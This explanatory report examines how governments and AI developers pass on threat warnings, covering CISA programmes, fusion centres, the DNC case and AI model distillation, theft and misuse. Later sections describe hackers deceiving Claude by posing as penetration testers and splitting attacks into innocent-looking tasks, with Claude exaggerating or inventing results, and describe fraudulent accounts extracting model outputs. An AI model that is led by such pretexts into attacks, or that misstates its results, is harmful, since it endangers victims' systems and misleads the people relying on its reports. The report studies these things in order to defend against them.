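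The auditors give several reasons for the fall in use. In 2020 DHS OIG blamed the small number of participants who contributed, late technical standards and a shortage of staff. Small agencies and companies could write an email about an attack but had nobody to convert it into the format the system required. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that a later audit found CISA had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping participants. These problems probably made each other worse, because a service with few contributors has little to attract new ones.

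For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied. All 10 were private organisations, and those the auditors interviewed found the service useful. People who still value a service are more likely to answer questions about it, so these replies don't show why so many others left.

The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant, although ISACs and security companies also pass the indicators on to their own members and customers. CISA agreed to weigh the costs against the benefits by June 2026. The Record reported that CISA had spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on its information-sharing capabilities but couldn't give auditors a detailed breakdown.

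CISA's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme shared 13,163 classified threat indicators in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023. CISA closed the programme in December 2023 after deciding that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than any assumed successes justified. An AI company therefore can't rely on the programme to block a hostile server for it.

### Why another audit was more positive

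The inspectors general of seven departments and offices reached a more favourable verdict in the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (IC OIG, 2025), compiled by the intelligence agencies' inspector general. They found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, and judged that federal agencies generally shared indicators with each other in a timely and adequate way.

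The two verdicts are compatible because the auditors asked different questions. The joint report checked whether agencies had complied with the 2015 Act. It counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that took a month to clear could pass. The users interviewed in 2022 described whether they could act on what they received.

For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked a wider range of people. It reviewed documents from 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations and interviewed their officials. The agencies used 11 methods to share cyber threats with infrastructure owners. At least a third of the 21 organisations named each of six challenges, including late delivery and limited access to classified information. One outside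 organisation said the FBI had briefed it about a threat some five months after the threat was identified.

Thirteen of the 14 agencies said they had started to deal with these challenges, but all 14 said they hadn't solved them. GAO recommended that CISA assess whether the existing mix of methods was best and whether to retire some. By September 2025, CISA had shown GAO agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings and other efforts, but no evidence that it had compared these with the methods it already used. An operator may therefore still receive similar warnings from several agencies and have to work out whether they describe the same danger.

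### The Senate's attack on fusion centres

The harshest official review was a Senate subcommittee's investigation of state and local fusion centres' work on terrorism, published in October 2012. Its staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports the centres produced over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres.

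Supporters of the centres responded to the Senate panel's criticisms within days. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) reports that the Department of Homeland Security objected that the data were two to three years old and said it had already fixed many of the problems. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the panel's parent committee, said that the centres had helped generate hundreds of tips behind FBI investigations then under way. He also criticised the investigators for ignoring finished reports that analysts in Washington had written from the centres' raw information. The National Governors Association also complained that the panel had relied on old information.

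Police organisations argued that it was unfair to judge the centres on terrorism alone, because they dealt with all crimes. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run a national programme for reporting suspicious activity, said the centres had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports in the previous year.

The defenders argued convincingly that the investigators had examined too little of the centres' work. But many of the defenders represented the centres or the police forces that used them, and a count of 25,000 reports measures how busy the centres were, not whether the reports helped anybody. The tips Lieberman cited are better evidence because the FBI thought them worth investigating, although an investigation can still find nothing.

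A false alarm in Illinois shows how a centre can mislead operators. In November 2011 the state's fusion centre reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no sign of an intrusion. The log-in from Russia belonged to a contractor who had checked the system at the utility's request while on holiday there months earlier, which the centre could have learned by phoning him.

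### Calling before the ransomware runs

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The criminals usually spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt anything. In late 2022, CISA began using that time to warn victims.

The tips come mainly from security researchers, internet infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies. A researcher might notice a computer contacting a server that a ransomware gang controls. The researcher tells CISA, which works out that the computer belongs to a school district. One of CISA's regional staff then tells the district what the researcher saw and recommends specific steps. If the victim is abroad, CISA passes the tip to the cyber response team in the victim's country.

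In March 2023 CISA said it had warned more than 60 organisations since the start of the year, and that many of them had removed the intruders before losing any data. It sent more than 1,200 notices in all of 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported in December 2025 that CISA credited the programme with preventing about $9 billion in economic damage since late 2022.

The number of notices alone can't support the $9 billion estimate. Even if CISA had sent 4,500 notices by then, the average saving would have to be $2 million per notice, including any that recipients ignored or didn't need. The estimate also requires assumptions about how many intrusions would have become full attacks and how much each attack would have cost. Without a notice, some gangs might have moved on to a richer victim, and some victims would have noticed the intruder themselves.

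The programme still has a convincing mechanism, because the recipient can check its own network, find the intruder and remove it, all of which can take less than a day. It works without secret intelligence, so CISA doesn't have to wait for another agency's permission. But it depends on researchers trusting particular officials enough to call them, so a centre can lose its best sources when one person leaves, even if it keeps its computers and procedures. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the official who had driven the programme resigned in December 2025, after the department ordered him to transfer to another agency.

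### Ukraine before and after the invasion

In January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, American agencies published general advice about Russian hackers' methods. US Cyber Command had also sent a team to search Ukrainian networks alongside local specialists. The Financial Times reported that the Americans found and removed data-destroying software at Ukraine's railways. Similar software went unnoticed at the border police and disabled computers at a crossing into Romania while refugees were trying to leave.

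That is about as close as these cases come to comparing a protected organisation with an unprotected one. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two organisations had different computers and the attackers may have treated them differently. But the trains kept running while nearly a million people used them to escape, so the search may have been extremely valuable.

Hours before Russia's invasion, Microsoft detected another piece of destructive software on Ukrainian computers. It told the Ukrainian government and updated its own antivirus product within three hours. The New York Times reported that a White House official, Anne Neuberger, then asked the company to share the details with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries, in case the software spread. Microsoft had seen the attack first, and the US government contributed its knowledge of who else might be in danger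 and its contacts in those countries.

Other attacks succeeded. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used Viasat's satellite network. The damage reached Germany, where a company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. CISA and the FBI published advice for satellite operators on 17 March, three weeks after the attack.

In April, Ukraine's cyber response team worked with Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET to stop an attack on an electricity supplier. The hackers had set their software to cut power at substations on 8 April, and a Ukrainian official said that two million people could have lost electricity. According to an earlier, unpublished government account, which officials later described as preliminary, nine substations were briefly switched off. The defenders probably prevented most of the damage, but exactly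 what happened is unclear from the public record.

American operators received warnings too. In its Shields Up campaign, CISA urged them to strengthen their defences, and in March President Biden said Russia was exploring options for cyber attacks on the United States. No large destructive attack on American infrastructure followed. The warnings may have helped, or Russia may never have intended to attack.

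### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

The FBI's warnings to the Democratic National Committee (DNC) show how an accurate warning can fail. Much of what is known comes from an internal memo by the man who took the FBI's calls. The New York Times described the memo in December 2016.

In September 2015 an FBI agent, Adrian Hawkins, telephoned the DNC. The switchboard put him through to the help desk, where he spoke to Yared Tamene, a technical-support contractor. Hawkins said that hackers had compromised at least one of the DNC's computers, and told Tamene to look for malware associated with "the Dukes", a group linked to the Russian government.

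Tamene wasn't a specialist in cyber attacks. He searched for the name on Google, looked briefly through the DNC's logs and found nothing. He also had no way of telling whether Hawkins was really from the FBI. Hawkins called repeatedly in October and left messages, but Tamene didn't return them because he had nothing to report.

In November Hawkins called again to say that one of the DNC's computers was sending information to Russia, and that the FBI thought a government might be responsible. The DNC's leaders still didn't hear about it. By March 2016 Tamene and his colleagues had met FBI agents at least twice and accepted that Hawkins was genuine. In April, around seven months after the first call, the DNC installed better monitoring tools, found an intruder with an administrator's powers and called in the security company CrowdStrike.

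Both sides could have acted differently. The FBI kept calling somebody who could neither verify the warning nor order an expensive response, when it could have sent an agent to his managers' offices across Washington. James Comey, then the FBI's director, later told Congress that with hindsight he would have walked over there himself. The DNC had no rule that a call from the FBI must go to somebody senior.

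A quick response to the calls in September 2015 wouldn't necessarily have saved the emails that WikiLeaks published in July 2016, because a different Russian group stole them. According to an American indictment, that group got into the DNC's network in April 2016 and took the messages between about 25 May and 1 June, when CrowdStrike was already at work. A quick response would have removed the first group sooner and might have left the DNC better prepared for the second.

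### Measuring what a warning prevented

Agencies usually count the warnings they send, because nobody can directly count attacks that didn't happen. Suppose CISA warns 100 organisations and criminals then encrypt the files of 20. Those 100 warnings prevented five attacks if criminals would otherwise have encrypted the files of 25 organisations, but 60 if they would otherwise have encrypted the files of 80.

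Finding the missing figure would require a comparison group of similar organisations that faced the same danger without a warning. CISA can't ethically withhold warnings from half the hospitals it knows are at risk, but it could compare the organisations it reached in time with those it identified too late or couldn't contact. This comparison would somewhat overstate the programme's benefit, because organisations that answer the telephone quickly may also have better security.

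GAO recommended in 2023 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cyber policy, adopt ways to measure the results of its information-sharing plans. The office disagreed. According to HSToday, it said that the field had no validated measures of this kind and that developing them would probably take years. By December 2024, officials from the office had told GAO that they were working on measures for the 2026 version of the plan.

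A centre could collect useful evidence sooner by recording, for each warning, when somebody first saw the threat, when the recipient got the message, whether the recipient found anything and what it did next. These records would show a five-month delay or a feed that nobody used, though they wouldn't prove that a warning prevented an attack.

### What would carry over to AI

The useful warnings in these cases reached somebody who could act, explained what was wrong, recommended a step and arrived before the damage was done. Agencies are well placed to reach the right person at a frontier AI developer, because there are so few of these companies that an agency could keep several names and phone numbers for each and test them every month. It could also agree with each company on a way to check that a caller is genuine. The FBI started only 19 security clearances for private recipients of cyber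 threat information in 2024. That is very few for a whole economy, but it would be enough for two or three people at each of several developers.

Deployers are much harder to reach because there are so many of them, and a small application company may have no security staff. Its cloud provider or the developer whose model it uses at least has a billing contact there and could pass on a warning, as national response teams do with tips about foreign ransomware victims. The warning would still need to get from the billing contact to someone who could act on it.

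Context matters even more for AI than for ordinary hacking. A fingerprint of a harmful file means roughly the same thing to everyone who receives it, while a burst of similar questions to a model may be innocent. An analyst can discuss the evidence with five developers, but doing so with thousands of deployers isn't practical. Deployers would need either a written explanation that covers their type of business or a sign that needs little interpretation, such as a stolen access key.

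Ransomware notices also benefit from security teams' long experience of isolating computers, replacing passwords and restoring files from backups. A developer warned of stolen credentials can take similar steps, but there is less agreement about what to do with a customer who might be seeking help with a weapon. An agency that only told a deployer to be vigilant would repeat the vaguest part of the call to the DNC.

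How fast a warning must travel depends on the threat. Telephone calls would be fast enough for a handful of developers, but only an automated feed could reach thousands of deployers within minutes. Experience with Automated Indicator Sharing suggests keeping such a feed small and checking each entry, because a mistaken entry could lead many companies to cut off the same innocent customer at once.

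A sector with so few developers would also be vulnerable to losing a single contributor. Automated Indicator Sharing had more than a hundred participants in 2022, and its volume still collapsed when one agency left. If one of five developers stopped sharing, the others might lose their only source of information about a campaign that ran mostly through that developer's accounts.

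## What warnings about stolen and copied models have been issued?

In most public cases of copied or stolen AI secrets, the company that owned them noticed the problem before any government agency warned it. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in February 2026. The White House backed the accusation in April without naming anybody, and the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in September. In their advisory, the agencies told each developer that the same companies were copying its rivals too. But some of the advisory's dates are impossible, and readers can't see the evidence behind them. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's model weights.

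### The companies speak first

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* recounts that OpenAI said soon afterwards that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

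A formal public complaint came a year later, when OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get round its defences. OpenAI published the letter, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The committee can hold hearings and propose laws, but it doesn't run a warning service, so the letter was better suited to winning political support than to alerting other developers.

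Google reported a smaller case the same month, in which someone asked its Gemini model 100,000 questions, according to Lawfare. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony that by April all the major American AI companies had made similar accusations.

Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

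| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, politically safe replies for Chinese users | Details of the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Details of the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
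| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Technical details, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says a single prompt could look harmless, and that the pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

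MiniMax was still copying Claude when Anthropic found out. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A prompt warning to OpenAI or Google might have helped them find MiniMax in their own logs. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and that some industry partners had seen the same activity on their own services. It didn't say who received the indicators or when.

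Readers couldn't verify much of this because Anthropic didn't publish the account records. Anthropic also used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. But Anthropic did outline how it had identified each company, which an intelligence agency often can't do.

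### The White House confirms the copying

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, told the heads of federal departments that foreign groups, mainly based in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments: the government would tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The first is in effect a promise of threat warnings.

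Kratsios didn't name any companies in the memorandum (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the following month, so the administration may have had diplomatic reasons for naming the companies only in private.

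Leaving out the three names probably did little harm, because anyone could read them in Anthropic's post. But a cloud company deciding whether to drop a customer with links to MiniMax would have wanted to know whether the government agreed with Anthropic.

According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that companies in the Frontier Model Forum were also sharing little about distillation with each other because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The Law Reform Institute, which wants more sharing, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued on cyber threats in 2014.

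The administration became more open in July, when a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic had released Fable only in June, so the accusation came much faster than earlier ones. But Moonshot had already built Kimi K3, and Anthropic couldn't remove Fable's answers from it.

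### The September advisory as a warning

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a much fuller account. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that Beijing directed it.

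The agencies recommend that American AI companies immediately do three things:

- look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use;
- subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training;
- share intelligence with other developers, cloud providers and resellers.

A developer can search its logs and change its models' answers alone, but it needs partners to share intelligence. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who should bring the companies together or what legal protection the companies would need. The lawyers who were holding back information in April therefore had no new reason to release it.

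For a company like Anthropic, the most useful new information was probably about its competitors. Anthropic could already see MiniMax's requests to Claude, but not which Gemini models MiniMax was using. The NSA, CISA and the FBI listed the American models that each Chinese company had copied and many of the skills it wanted. Alibaba, for example, had used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' customer service conversations. If OpenAI's staff found a pool of accounts generating such conversations day and night, they would have one more reason to look for a link to Alibaba.

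The advisory also gives cautious companies an official document to cite. A security manager at a cloud provider could show it to a sales director who doesn't want to lose a large customer, and it might be more persuasive than a blog post by one of the provider's suppliers.

Much of the advisory was already public. More than six months earlier, Anthropic had described MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new Claude model and DeepSeek's attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. SecureWorld's summary of the advisory includes both points. The agencies may have confirmed them from their own sources or taken them from Anthropic, and readers who can't tell which may count the same evidence twice.

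The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. That is hard to judge from totals in the billions of tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even a hundred billion would be less than 1 percent of that. But developers use far less text in the later stages of training, where good answers from a stronger model can teach a weaker one much more. In April, Just Security said the government should establish how much each company depended on distillation, which the published totals don't show.

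The TLP:CLEAR label lets anyone read and share the advisory, which suits a threat that could involve hundreds of cloud companies and resellers. The six accused companies can read it too, and they now know that American developers may secretly give them worse answers. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users may start to doubt the answers they get, and that a developer could mistake a large business or a team testing models for a distiller. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not suspected distillers, when they change answers.

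Infrastructure operators had little use for the advisory. WaterISAC passed it on two days later in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), noting that it fell outside the water sector's usual concerns. WaterISAC suggested that water companies ask their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse and data extraction. This is sensible advice for choosing a supplier, but it doesn't give water companies anything to do immediately.

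### Dates that can't be right

Anyone with a list of release dates can find mistakes in the advisory. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of those models came out too late:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Why the date doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | DeepSeek had already released R1 in January |
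| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | After mid-2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | After mid-2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Well after mid-2025 |

"Mid-2025" might include early August, but not late September. Some of the errors may have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and forgotten to extend the dates, or an analyst may have merged reports about different periods into one list. In either case, DeepSeek could have distilled all twelve models and the sentence would still be wrong. A worse possibility is that a source was unreliable and nobody checked.

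The agencies' list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. Moonshot wouldn't have needed a false account to use that model, so it doesn't belong on a list of restricted models that Moonshot secretly copied, unless the agencies know something they left out.

The agencies don't appear to have issued a correction. On 2 December NSA still listed the advisory once, under its original date of 8 September. Its list did mark updated versions of two other documents that autumn.

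Developers can handle these errors better than other recipients. Anthropic knows when it released Sonnet 4.5 and can check its own logs. Its analysts would find no requests to that model in the period the advisory gives, so they would need to search later months too. A cloud reseller sees only its own part of the traffic, and a foreign government that the United States asks to act against DeepSeek may have no records at all. Neither can tell whether the agencies mistyped a date or misunderstood their intelligence.

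The advisory's errors don't undermine its advice on detection, since a pool of accounts that runs day and night is suspicious whichever model it uses. The errors matter more if officials rely on the advisory to justify sanctions, because DeepSeek could use the impossible dates to cast doubt on the whole accusation.

The agencies could reduce the damage by publishing a dated correction. They could also mark which claims come from companies, which from intelligence and which are inferences, without revealing how they obtained secret material. Staff at Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have spotted the mistakes in a draft. An agency can ask a developer whether a list of the developer's own products is correct without sharing its sources.

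### Is distillation theft?

China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress.

Some critics outside China object to the word "theft". *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, argues that the Chinese companies used the same public interface as everybody else and took no weights or source code. The columnist compares this to working out a recipe by tasting the dish rather than stealing the recipe book. He also points out that Kratsios concedes in NSTM-4 that the copies don't match the original's full performance.

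The column also claims, without giving a source, that American companies routinely distil each other's models. Engadget offers better evidence, citing an announcement in which OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. OpenAI competes with xAI and was in a lawsuit with Musk, but he made the admission in court. Tom's Hardware adds that American developers trained their models on pirated books and material copied from websites.

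American officials accept the technique itself but object to false accounts, disguised origins and the breach of terms that forbid it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a company there can't claim to have been an ordinary customer. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyber attacks.

These replies justify closing the accounts, but they don't quite show that distillation is theft. An American company that secretly broke the same terms would have done much the same thing to its rival, apart from getting around the restrictions on China. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that NSTM-4 treats existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate for large-scale distillation. The White House would have had less reason to call those laws inadequate if distillation were plainly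 theft under them.

The dispute matters less for a threat warning than for a court, because a developer can use a warning to enforce its own terms whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The word does matter when officials decide how urgently to pass on information or Congress decides whom to punish.

### Defences after the advisory, and the theft bill

In October, Anthropic limited users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation and separated its models more strictly from each other to make their reasoning harder to extract (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The company had been working on countermeasures since at least February, so the September advisory may not have prompted these changes.

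By November, some observers thought such defences were slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with them and an estimate that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind American ones. The United States had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, so it is unclear how much of any slowdown the defences caused.

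The accusations may have influenced ByteDance, which the agencies didn't name. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI staff to stop distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, were fear of the White House and Zhang's belief that a company can't overtake a rival by copying it.

Foreign buyers have also been purchasing records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware. Account checks won't catch a buyer who never opens an account, so the developer may need a tip from an intelligence agency or another company to learn of the trade.

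The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, the day before the White House issued NSTM-4. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies behind distillation campaigns and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years. Officials would then decide whether to add the companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. The President could also freeze their property.

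The bill would create a confidential channel through which developers could voluntarily report distillation to the government. Just Security presumes that, in practice, officials would also use it to send information back. A developer would have more reason to report suspicious accounts if Congress required agencies to tell it what they learned from those accounts.

The bill's critics worry about its definition of an attack. 何 reports that the definition relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. Congress could end up imposing federal sanctions for breaking rules that OpenAI or Anthropic wrote. The critics would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, because the list might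 otherwise rest on unverified claims by the company's American competitors. That demand is reasonable, given the impossible dates in the September advisory.

Industry groups have raised a different objection, that the bill would burden American cloud providers. If the government listed a Chinese developer, the providers would have to check which of their customers were connected to it.

The bill had not become law by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. The annual defence bill was probably its best chance, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported that negotiators had cleared three other China measures for inclusion, all about chips and chipmaking machines. Eastland doesn't mention the theft bill, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that negotiators left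 it out.

If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. The government doesn't need the bill to warn developers or to use the Entity List, but as of mid-October it hadn't added any of the Chinese companies to the list over distillation, Zhou reported.

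Two members of the House introduced a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would help a warning centre because developers could report the same kind of event in the same terms.

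### Stolen secrets and weights

In the best-known cases of people taking an AI company's secrets, there is no public record that the government warned the company first. According to the indictment of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google discovered his uploads at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after they began. It had just learned that Ding had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched his past activity on its network, and the FBI searched his home in January 2024.

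Many people had presumably seen Ding at the conference, so an official who heard about it might have been able to tell Google without exposing a secret source. But the official would have needed to know that he still worked for Google. An agency that follows Chinese start-ups could know that Ding had been on stage, and Google could know that he was still on its staff.

In the OpenAI recorder case, too, the company alerted the FBI. The claims against the engineer are allegations unless proved in court. No public account suggests that whichever company ran the chatbot warned anyone about the earlier prompts.

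OpenAI handled an earlier intrusion differently. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum at the company early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because its leaders believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The FBI therefore could not compare the intrusion with others it knew about, which might have confirmed or contradicted that belief.

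People have leaked model weights before, but there is no public evidence that anyone has leaked those of the most advanced closed models. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta started giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Once the files were circulating publicly, a warning could no longer keep them secret.

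As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the developer may not notice. A developer that does notice may keep quiet, and an intelligence service that finds stolen weights abroad may do the same to protect its source. An agency could also have privately warned a developer in time to prevent a theft, and neither would have had much reason to announce it.

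## What warnings about misuse and dangerous capabilities have been passed on?

Developers have warned victims and authorities about hackers within days, but they have often taken months to tell everyone else. In the best-documented case, Anthropic contacted victims and officials within about ten days of noticing a Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025. Infrastructure operators received a more unusual warning in December 2026, after AI companies privately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption. Officials told the operators what to do without explaining the problem. Warnings about biological weapons are harder to pass on than either of these, because there are few real cases to learn from and the details could help an attacker.

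### How developers notice misuse

Developers usually screen messages with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden use and send worrying cases to staff. Investigators also look for clusters of accounts that share an address, a payment card or a pattern of work.

In February 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts connected to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people used the cluster to write and translate posts for Rybar's own social media accounts, and to write batches of comments that appeared on X and Telegram under accounts with no visible link to Rybar. Although X could see the accounts on its platform, OpenAI could see that the same people were writing for them and for Rybar's own accounts.

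Other investigations benefit from outside tips, including published ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already written about. In at least one case, someone reportedly sent fraudulent emails from the same address they used to open a ChatGPT account. A developer can search its sign-up records for such an address without judging anyone's conversations.

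Some evidence of misuse is visible only to the developer. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a group that invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The group asked ChatGPT for code to automate its log-ins on several platforms and for help with its internal work reports, which described how it was trying to avoid exposure.

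People who misuse one model may also use another. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation, and OpenAI realised it had disrupted the same people the year before. OpenAI (2025) credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed that March to share information about threats with each other, but by OpenAI's account the information it used came from a public report.

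### A campaign against thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

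The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second. The attack went on long enough for Anthropic's monitoring to detect it.

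Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, contacted affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also notified industry partners. It hasn't said how many victims it contacted, which authorities it told, or on which day.

Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size but could be too long for a victim. In one type of operation that Anthropic describes, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the contents and sorted them by their value to a spy, all in two to six hours. A company warned a week later could remove the hackers and replace its passwords, but it couldn't undo the theft.

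Anthropic had reason to check its evidence before warning anyone. Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A developer that relied on its logs alone might therefore tell a bank about a break-in that never happened. But the bank could check its systems quickly, so an early warning labelled as unconfirmed would probably have done less harm than a late one.

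Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Its report contains no network addresses or file fingerprints, so a power company that read it would have learned that such attacks were possible but would have had nothing to search its logs for. Fingerprints might not have helped much, because the hackers relied on freely available tools that legitimate testers also use. The addresses of the hackers' servers would have been more useful, at least until the hackers switched to new ones.

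### More detail, but few dates

Anthropic published a much longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on 10 September. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some were up to nine months old by then. The operations included hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons development and distillation, and used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no such misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

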